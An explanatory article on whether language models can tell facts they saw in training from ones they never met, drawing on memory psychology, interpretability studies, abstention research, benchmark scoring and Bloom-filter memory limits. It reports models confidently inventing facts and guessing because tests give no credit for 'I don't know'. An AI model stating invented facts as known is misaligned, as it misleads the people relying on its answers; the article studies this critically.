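# Separating episodic memory from generalization so that AI systems know what they know

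## What does it mean for an AI system to know whether it has seen a fact?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. They learn general skills, such as grammar and translation, and many particular facts, such as who wrote a book or when a war ended. The model stores both in the same set of numbers. When someone asks for a fact that was not in its training text, the model often produces a fluent, specific falsehood in the same tone it uses for things it learned well. Researchers use the term hallucination for a confident, plausible statement that is false or has no basis in what the model learned or was given.

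One suggested remedy, based on theories of human and animal memory, would give the system one store for particular items and another for general patterns. The system would check the first store before claiming to know anything. The aim is a reliable *seen-before judgment*, an answer to whether the system has encountered a given fact in training or at any time since. People who ask for this judgment often want to know something else, such as whether the fact is true.

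### How facts and skills end up in the same weights

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Engineers start with a network whose weights (billions of adjustable numbers) are random, feed it text, and adjust the weights so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong (2021), in *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes upward as

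*L* = Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ; **W**)

where *x*₀ to *x*ₜ are the words so far, *x*ₜ₊₁ is the word that follows, **W** stands for the weights, and the sum runs over every position in the training text.

This formula doesn't separate one kind of knowledge from another. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. That Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him at some place and time is common knowledge that carries over to everyone else. The date, the town of Ajaccio and the name Letizia Bonaparte are specific to him. When a model predicts any of these words badly, training makes the same sort of correction to the same weights. It doesn't attach a date or author to the correction, and countless later corrections change those weights again. A model may well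 learn that a certain encyclopedia contains a certain claim, but that is another claim in the weights, not a record of what the model read.

Information held this way is called *parametric memory*. It is awkward to inspect because, as Yogatama and colleagues point out, one mostly has to ask the model something and look at the response. It also differs from a database, where every query about a fact reaches the same entry. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that facts a model acquires on one task during training often fail to appear on others, and that different tasks rely on different subsets of the weights for the same fact. If a fact has no single location, it is hard to see where a label giving its source would go.

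### Four questions about one bridge

These questions about a fact are easy to run together:

1. Was it in the training data, or in anything the system met later?
2. Can the system recall it?
3. Is it true?
4. Is the system's confidence in it accurate?

Imagine a small road bridge, the Marl Bridge, which opened in 1934. Someone asks a language model for the year.

| What the training text contained | The model's answer | Had it seen a year? | Did it recall that year? | Is the answer true? |
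|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local history giving 1934 | 1934 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same local history | 1951 | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing about the bridge | 1934, a guess from the age of nearby bridges | No | No | Yes |
| A leaflet that misprints the year as 1943 | 1943 | Yes | Yes | No |

The cleanest way to find out whether the model saw a year in training is to search the training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for nanochat, a family of small models with a public training corpus. They indexed its 97 million documents, searched them for the answers to standard quiz questions, and used another language model to remove coincidental matches. Of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, 66.2% had an answer in the corpus. A negative result only means that the search found nothing, but it seems reliable, since one of the larger nanochat models correctly answered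 just 0.8% of the questions for which the search found no answer.

Each supporting document in the index also has an identifier that points to the exact file and row it came from. This record of an item's source is called *provenance*, and nanochat has no such record.

Models often failed to produce answers they had seen. On questions with answers in the corpus, the largest nanochat models, with about 2.2 billion weights, gave an exactly matching answer roughly a quarter of the time, and the smallest did so less than 1% of the time. For models of this size, the second row of the bridge example is the normal case.

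Much larger models store far more, though "forgotten" is then often the wrong word for what they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, in at least one of two test formats, in more than half of its gradable responses. They counted it as *known* only if the model passed the same mark on all four of a set of ordinary questions, two of which ran the fact backwards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they could not directly recall 26–34% of them, and still missed 11–12% when allowed to reason before answering. A model like this might finish the local history's own sentence with "1934" and then fail when asked which bridge opened that year. So a failure to recall is weak evidence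 that the model never saw the fact. (Encoding is itself only a stand-in for having seen something, since these models' training data is not public.)

Conversely, a model can state a fact correctly without having seen it. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or may be guessing because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, an older model, that earlier research had treated as recall. They judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts of this kind. They also asked models about invented people, so there were no facts to memorize, and collected thousands of predictions that stayed the same when they reworded the question. I take this as a warning against testing memory by asking a question several times and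 trusting the answer that recurs.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the misprinted leaflet. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and gives the Tokyo Games of 2021. After Paris 2024 that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so a perfect memory would not have prevented it. *HalluLens* does not call this a hallucination, because it reserves the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. Under the wider definition used here, the answer is a hallucination because it is false.

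The table has no column for confidence because a single answer cannot show whether a system is *calibrated*. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. A calibrated system with no information would have given each date a probability of roughly 1 in 365, which requires no memory of the birthday. The same paper notes that a model can even be calibrated, in its technical sense, by spreading probability evenly over every possible string, without any knowledge of the language. Good calibration tells a user how far to trust an answer, but not whether the system has seen the fact.

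### Scoring the answer "seen"

In a standard recognition test, psychologists show people a list of items, then show them a mixture of old and new items and ask which are which. In the terms set out in *BRAND*, a database on how well people recognize brands and logos, calling an old item old is a *hit* and calling it new is a *miss*. Calling a new item old is a *false alarm*, and calling it new is a *correct rejection*. For an AI system, a hit means answering "seen" about something it did see, and a false alarm means answering "seen" about something it never saw.

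The Marl Bridge example shows why this scoring has to ignore truth. A model that labels its lucky guess of 1934 as "seen" commits a false alarm, although the year is right, and one that labels the misprinted 1943 as "seen" scores a hit. Grading these judgments by whether the year is correct would reverse both results.

Hits alone prove nothing either, since a system that always answers "seen" never misses. Signal detection theory deals with this by treating recognition as a signal and a threshold. As *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describes it, old items produce stronger memory signals on average than new ones, and a person answers "old" when the signal passes some criterion. The distance between the two groups of signals is

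*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Take one system with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, and another with 99% hits and 40% false alarms. Both have a *d′* of about 2.6. The second has no better memory than the first; it just answers "seen" more readily. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and only a better signal reduces both.

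Even *d′* can mislead when either the hit rate or the false-alarm rate barely varies between models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell pairs of items they had imagined from pairs they had perceived. All the models identified the imagined pairs almost perfectly, so the differences in *d′* between models reflected only false alarms.

A system that finds no memory of a fact can respond with *abstention*. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines this as refusing to answer a query, including because of possible harm. Here, we are concerned only with refusals because the knowledge is missing. A system with no record of the Marl Bridge could instead say so and guess a date in the 1930s based on nearby bridges, which is honest and probably more useful than refusing to answer.

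Some of the failure to abstain has little to do with memory. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when it doesn't know. *Twin Worlds* (2026) similarly argues that developers train models mainly to do well on benchmarks, and that even large models often fail to abstain when they should. Storing facts separately would not remove the incentive to guess.

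### Episodic and semantic memory

The terms for the two stores come from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who distinguished *episodic* from *semantic* memory in 1972. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) quote his definitions in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*. Episodic memory concerns "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. Semantic memory is a "mental thesaurus" of words, concepts and the relations among them. In an example from *Context Size and Set Size Effects*, knowing that "dog" is "Hund" in German is semantic memory, while remembering the moment of learning it is episodic.

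Hoerl and McCormack (2024) stress in *The history of episodic memory* that, for Tulving, awareness of oneself in a past time distinguished episodic memory, while semantic memory could handle dates like any other concept. Knowing that the Marl Bridge opened in 1934 is therefore semantic memory even though the fact includes a date, whereas remembering a wet afternoon spent reading the plaque on the bridge is episodic.

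Tulving at first wrote that he spoke of two stores mainly "for the convenience of communication". *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* likewise describes the division between episodic and semantic memory as a useful heuristic that later researchers turned into two cleanly separate kinds of memory. The boundary between them does blur. For example, someone who retells a childhood story often enough may end up knowing that it happened without really remembering it.

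Machine learning uses the word "episodic" even more loosely. Yogatama and colleagues applied it to a table with one entry for every word in the training text, each pairing a numerical summary of the preceding context with the word that came next. The entries are particular, but nothing in that description gives them a date or a source. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set a stricter standard. They want a memory that lasts, can be reasoned about explicitly, forms after a single exposure, belongs to one specific occasion, and keeps its context, such as when, where and why the event occurred. They judge that ordinary searchable text databases last and support explicit reasoning but lack the context, and that it is doubtful whether they meet the other two requirements.

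A database of facts without dates or sources is therefore episodic only in a loose sense. It may be enough for telling whether a fact was seen, since an entry's presence shows that the fact entered the store somehow. It is not enough when entries conflict. If the store contains both 1934 and 1943 for the Marl Bridge, the entries alone give no basis for choosing between them. A record of sources would show that one year came from a local history and the other from a tourist leaflet.

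### The two-store proposal

In *Knowledge and memory*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) describes asking Claude how to do something with a library for the programming language Ruby. Claude invented three methods in a row. Sloan admits to being someone who would have guessed the same names if forced to, but held back because a check of memory turned up "no record of ever learning them in the first place". For most Ruby methods Sloan does know, memory holds no exact time and place of learning, only "some tag, some tether". Human memory may not work as Sloan describes, but an ordinary language model lacks a way to notice that it never learned a plausible answer.

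The proposal is to build that in by keeping particular items in one store, preferably with provenance, while another part of the system learns general patterns. When asked about the Marl Bridge, the system first searches the item store. If it finds an entry, it answers and can cite the source. If it finds none, it abstains or labels its answer as a guess. The pattern learner supplies the language and reasoning in either case. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) starts with the pattern learner, replacing names with placeholders throughout the training text so that the model has little chance to attach facts to them.

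Finding no entry is only informative if the store is close to complete. Sloan's inference from "no record" to "never learned it" works to the extent that learning normally leaves a record. An AI system that stored half of what it read would wrongly conclude that it had never seen the other half. The search must also recognize a fact when it is worded differently, without accepting one that is merely similar. It can also be unclear which store a piece of knowledge belongs in. The Napoleon sentence is easy to divide, but much knowledge is neither a single particular nor a fully general pattern. For example, "most bridges in this valley date from the 1930s" is a generalization, but a person could also have read it in a book.

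Sloan doesn't expect any of this to be enough. He compares a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, to a scratchpad of notes that someone finds on waking in a hotel room and doesn't remember writing. Sloan thinks hallucination will remain a serious problem until a new kind of model goes out into the world and in some sense lives in it. The two-store proposal offers much less than that. But to judge whether it has seen a fact, a system only needs notes that are nearly complete, easy to search and traceable to a source, even if they don't feel like memories.

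## How well do ordinary language models tell what they know from what they do not?

A second store is only worth adding if it helps a system notice gaps in its knowledge better than an ordinary language model does. Ordinary models can already do this to some extent. Researchers can train one to predict which questions it will answer correctly, and they can find signals inside it that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But these predictions and signals track whether the model could produce an answer, or whether a name is familiar, more closely than whether it has seen the particular fact. Models also often answer even when the signals suggest they don't know the answer.

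### Training a model to predict its own success

An early attempt was *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had their models answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a new training set. They then attached a small extra output to the network and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

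This worked well on new trivia questions. Suppose someone picks one question that the model usually gets right and another that it usually gets wrong. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, gave the higher P(IK) to the right one about 86% of the time, where coin-flipping would manage 50%. This measure has the name AUROC, and researchers usually write it as a number between 0 and 1. The results were less even on other kinds of question:

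| Kind of question | AUROC after training P(IK) on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained only on trivia gave low confidence scores to nearly all story passages, including ones it could complete. Training on the same kind of task largely fixed this, but a user can't tell in advance which kinds of question a model was trained on.

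Even when P(IK) is accurate, it doesn't measure whether a model has seen the answer before. A model can add two numbers it has never seen added together, and it can answer other questions correctly by luck. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by naming numbers at random. P(IK) also depends on the text in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The rise is sensible, since the model could now read the answer, but P(IK) doesn't distinguish a remembered fact from one in the prompt.

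P(IK) may mostly measure how hard a question sounds. Someone could guess that the opening year of the Marl Bridge is obscure without knowing anything about what a model has read. To test this possibility, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that had learned from different text, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on the questions only model B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on the questions only model A could answer. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but it raised P(IK) by only about six percentage points.

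### Signals for familiar names

Other researchers have looked for this information inside the network. As a model reads, each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers can then see which texts activate a feature, and can turn it up or down to see what changes.

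In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this to Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got everything wrong, and they dropped the rest. Then they searched for features that were active at the end of names in one group and hardly ever in the other.

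They found such features, and the same ones worked for all four kinds of item. One is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another, for unknown names, is active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown names were active more often on these.

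These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. (These were strong pushes, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the larger model.)

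The model seems to process a name in roughly three stages. Early layers combine the pieces of the name. Features for known and unknown names then become active in the middle layers. Later, parts of the network called attention heads retrieve the requested fact from the name, and the known-name feature strengthens their attention to the name while the unknown-name feature weakens it. These features exist before the model is trained to hold conversations, and that training seems to connect them to phrases such as "I don't have access to that information".

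Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports something similar in Claude. It describes a circuit that separates familiar from unfamiliar names and so determines whether the model answers or says it does not know, and it reports that misfires of this circuit can cause hallucinations. Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie* recounts a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers suppressed the refusal pathway and stimulated the features for known names, Claude confidently made something up about him.

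Such a misfire could happen without anyone interfering, because the signal reflects whether the name is familiar, not whether the model knows the particular fact the user wants. Suppose someone asks for the name of Astrid Lindgren's dentist. The model has learned plenty about Lindgren, so the known-name signal is strong and the tendency to refuse is weak. The attention heads then search for a name the model never learned, and the model produces a plausible Swedish surname. In scoring terms, recognizing Lindgren's name is a hit, and it leads to a false alarm when the model treats the dentist's name as known. The same question about an author the model had never come across would have been more likely to get "I don't know".

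Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model "Are you sure you know…?" as a yes-or-no question, it tended to answer yes even for unknown names. So the features were a better guide to what the model knew than its own answers. The researchers also found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that predicted wrong answers before the model gave them, with an AUROC of about 0.73. This feature is active on text about things that nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It is closer to what a user needs because it responds to the whole question, but it still misses many errors.

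### Answering despite the warning signs

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model answers a question even when it contains signs that it can't. The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions: open questions with no definite answer, reading-comprehension questions whose passage lacks the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

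Just before a model produces the first word of its reply, it has a score for every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other words:

Δ = (best score for answering) − (best score for abstaining)

A positive Δ means the model favors answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models contained useful information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, Δ was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

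To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each attention head and to each of the network's other main processing blocks. They set the dials to make Δ higher on answerable questions and lower on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the dials towards "on" and then while pushing them towards "off". Most dials moved in the direction they were pushed. Those that did not were attached to the parts that mattered for the decision, typically about 5% of the total.

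Parts that favour answering tended to come earlier in the network, and parts that favour abstaining tended to come later. On a typical bad answer, the early parts moved the model towards answering, and the late parts were too weak to reverse this. However, removing the parts that favour answering mostly turned abstentions into answers, instead of making the models abstain more, as expected. Those parts also seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable.

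In one experiment, moderately strengthening the abstention parts cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. In signal detection theory, this is moving the threshold without improving the signal. Nguyen and colleagues did better by training a small separate network to read the individual parts before the model adds them together. That raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to about 13%. So a model's parts contain some information about its limits that is lost in its final decision.

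That is encouraging for ordinary models, but the experiment doesn't directly test memory for facts. A question with no definite answer is unanswerable however much a model has read, and a missing document is a gap in the input. Nguyen and colleagues say they didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, and a wrong year for the Marl Bridge would be one.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

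A model can also make the opposite mistake and fail to produce a fact it learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues' tests of encoded and known facts suggested that this is common in large models, but nobody outside the companies that build them can see exactly what those models were trained on. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, avoided this problem by inventing countries and capitals and training small models on them.

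The researchers trained two copies of a model in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements, of the form "The capital of A is B". They trained the other copy on the same facts written in five forms, including a question with its answer and a short line such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. They then tested both copies on some of the new facts in several wordings.

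When the test began "The capital of X is", both copies gave the right capital more than 99% of the time. When it began "- Capital of X:", like an item in a list, the copy with varied practice was right 97.7% of the time and the other 0.0%. Neither copy had seen that exact wording before. The weaker copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts.

The difference lay in the model's internal state just before the answer. When Jang and colleagues kept the list wording but replaced that state with the one from the ordinary statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Using a state from a question about a different country raised it to 95.1%, so the replacement wasn't simply supplying the answer. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the ordinary statement from 99.7% to 2.3%.

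A model that says "I don't know" when it fails to produce the capital reports its failure accurately, but the same answer to "have you seen this?" is wrong, because the model has seen it. A method like P(IK), which learns from the model's successes and failures, would learn to repeat that mistake for the list wording.

Real models have been trained on far more wordings than the weaker copy was, so they should rarely fail this completely. One model that Jang and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion weights, got about 60% right in the list wording without the varied training. The facts in the first stage needn't be true. Training on the wrong capitals raised later accuracy in the list wording from 0% to 64%. Retrieval is partly a general skill that a model can learn separately from the facts, which fits the idea of dividing a system into a store and a part that uses it.

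### Working out from the outside what a model has read

*Membership inference* is the attempt to decide from a model's outputs whether a certain text was in its training data. It is closer than P(IK) to a test of whether the model has seen something before, although an outside tester makes the judgment. The simplest version computes the probability that the model assigns to the text and counts the text as seen if that probability is above some threshold, since training raises the probability of the text that a model learns from.

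Training on a text also raises the probability a model assigns to similar text, so a high probability doesn't show that the model has read a particular sentence. A model will assign a high probability to a dull sentence about the weather whether or not it was trained on that exact sentence, while a strange sentence that it read once may still get a low probability. A tester can correct for this by checking whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with a second model that wasn't trained on it. Kadavath and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared models A and B to separate what one model knew from how hard the questions were. Finding a suitable second model is harder when a company doesn't disclose its model's training data.

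Showing that a model never read a particular document also doesn't show that it never met the facts in it, since many documents could give, for example, the opening year of the Marl Bridge. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a test in the wrong wording could also make a learned fact look new. Anyone who has the training data can avoid most of these problems by searching it, as Gu and colleagues did for nanochat. But any system needs a minimum amount of memory to keep its false alarms below a given rate, so if a model retains only faint traces of what it read, no test of those traces can give a reliable answer.

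Some theorists define hallucination by whether a statement appears in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a model that learns from Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. Whether a statement is true doesn't affect whether it counts as a hallucination, just as it doesn't affect how a seen-before judgment is scored.

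### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai and Vempala later extended this theory with others, and used it to explain why models guess in the first place. Kalai and colleagues begin with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their central idea is that producing only valid statements is harder than recognizing valid ones. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Now use the model as a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

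error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, the misclassification rate is how often the judge is wrong about the mixture, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that threshold.

Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday never appears in the training text, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every error but wrong about the true date, which makes up half the mixture, so its misclassification rate is one half. Here *δ* is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which matches the error rate of picking a date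 at random.

The theory also predicts that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all, and the share of one-offs estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Country capitals appear repeatedly in the training text, so models rarely get them wrong.

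Better memory alone would not avoid this result. A model that remembered every birthday it read could still be asked about birthdays it never read. If it imitates text in which people state birthdays without hesitation, it will state those too. To avoid this, it has to abstain more often than the people who wrote the text, and then it is no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense. Because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

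Later training could teach a model to say when it does not know, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this an *open rubric*. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering. That is more than zero only when

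*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only above 90%. The same model can then guess freely in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious. This scoring no longer penalizes the model for using the information it has, though it gives the model no new information about what it has seen.

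### How often recent models guess wrong

Kalai and colleagues also tried this on four leading models from 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the basic condition, they asked each question without mentioning the scoring. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

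| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Abstained, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The model with the most correct answers was not the best at recognizing when it didn't know. Gemini 3 Pro answered by far the most questions correctly, but it almost never abstained when it didn't have the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest correct answers and abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right. The table is better evidence about the general problem than about which company is ahead, because Kalai and colleagues used the default settings and didn't try to make the comparison between companies fair. Newer models have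 also since replaced all four.

Telling the models about the scoring helped. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. So incentives explain some of the guessing. But when the stated penalty was 3 points or more, all four models still overestimated how often they were right. Without the safeguard, they scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

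The safeguard removed many more errors, but also some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell by about 19 percentage points and its right answers by 10. The wrong answers that remained, between 9% and 20% of all questions, got through because the model judged its two attempts consistent. A model can repeat an answer without having learned it anywhere, as with the guesses about invented people that Saynova, Hagström and colleagues collected.

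## How much memory does a reliable "seen or not seen" answer take?

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied a simplified version of the seen-before judgment called *membership testing*. A program records a collection of items and must later say whether a given item belongs to it. A program that stores every item in full never makes a mistake, but one with much less memory must sometimes answer wrongly, and there is a mathematical limit on how low its error rate can be. This limit applies to neural networks as well as databases, so it gives the minimum memory either one needs for a reliable "seen" answer.

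### How a Bloom filter works

The best-known membership tester is the Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom proposed in 1970. It has a long row of bits, all starting at 0, and several *hash functions*. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. In a Bloom filter, each number gives a position in the row.

To record "The Marl Bridge opened in 1934" in a Bloom filter, the program runs the sentence through every hash function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To check a sentence later, it computes that sentence's positions and looks up the bits there. If any of them is 0, the program answers "not seen", which is always correct because recording the sentence would have set them all to 1. If they are all 1, it answers "seen", which can be a false alarm because other sentences may have set the same bits.

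With *n* recorded items, *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the false-alarm rate is roughly

*ε* ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With the best choice of *k*, the filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/*ε*) bits per item. A 1% false-alarm rate takes 9.6 bits, and each further tenfold cut takes another 4.8. Item length doesn't matter, because the filter doesn't store the text.

Researchers have built such filters for the training data of language models. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) recorded the Pile, a large public collection of training text, at about 14 bits per short stretch of text. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a similar filter for 50-character strings from a programming model's training code. It takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data, and the developers use it for a quick first check on whether the model's output overlaps with its training code.

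### The least memory per fact

A Bloom filter uses slightly more memory than necessary. An ideal tester that never misses a recorded item needs only log₂(1/*ε*) bits per item, a limit that Carter and colleagues first proved in 1978. Suppose a tester has recorded a few claims from a huge list, and it accepts all of those and 1% of the others (*ε* = 0.01). Running the whole list through the tester narrows the search for the recorded claims to about a hundredth of the list. Narrowing the search for one claim by a factor of 100 takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, yes-or-no answers, so the tester must hold at least that many bits for each recorded claim.

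*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) extends this limit to testers that sometimes miss recorded claims, and to testers that give a confidence score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. In the paper, a "fact" is a recorded claim, and any other claim is a "non-fact", even if it is true. Seen-before judgments are scored the same way.

Their theorem uses a quantity called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of facts that receive the score *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the share of non-facts that receive it. Then

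KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all possible scores. In words, take the score of a typical fact, ask how many times more common that score is among facts than among non-facts, and average the logarithm of the answer over all the facts. If facts and non-facts get the same scores equally often, the divergence is 0 and the scores are useless. If facts get scores that no non-fact ever gets, it is infinite.

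The theorem concerns facts that are rare among plausible claims and have no pattern that would let anyone guess them. Suppose we limit how badly the tester may do on facts and on non-facts. Guo and Li prove that the least memory needed per fact, in bits, is the smallest KL divergence of any pair of score distributions within those limits, and that a suitable design can get arbitrarily close to this minimum.

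For a plain yes or no with hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the least memory per fact is

*h* log₂(*h*/*f*) + (1 − *h*) log₂[(1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)]

which shrinks to log₂(1/*f*) when there are no misses. The figures below follow from this formula.

| Hits | False alarms | Least memory per fact | Least memory for a billion facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.5 bits | 0.32 GB |
| 100% | 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.42 GB |
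| 90% | 1% | 5.5 bits | 0.69 GB |
| 100% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.83 GB |
| 100% | 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 2.5 GB |

Forgetting a tenth of the facts saves only about one bit of memory per fact. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million triples the memory to 2.5 gigabytes, which still fits easily on a phone.

A tester that never gives false alarms, however, needs memory that grows without limit as the number of possible claims increases. In one of their experiments, Guo and Li use a collection of 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, out of 26¹⁵ possible strings. Recording exactly which strings are in the collection takes about 58 bits per collected string, compared with about 71 bits to write each one out.

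### What the same memory costs inside a network

A neural network can't store information as efficiently as a disk. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and compared the number of weights with the information in the facts the models could reproduce. After enough training, the models held about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, almost regardless of their size and shape. At 2 bits per weight, judging whether a fact is among a billion seen before, with a one-in-a-million error rate, would fill about 10 billion weights and leave no room in them for grammar or reasoning.

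Other estimates are somewhat higher. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which would reduce the 10 billion weights to about 5.5 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a plausible range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

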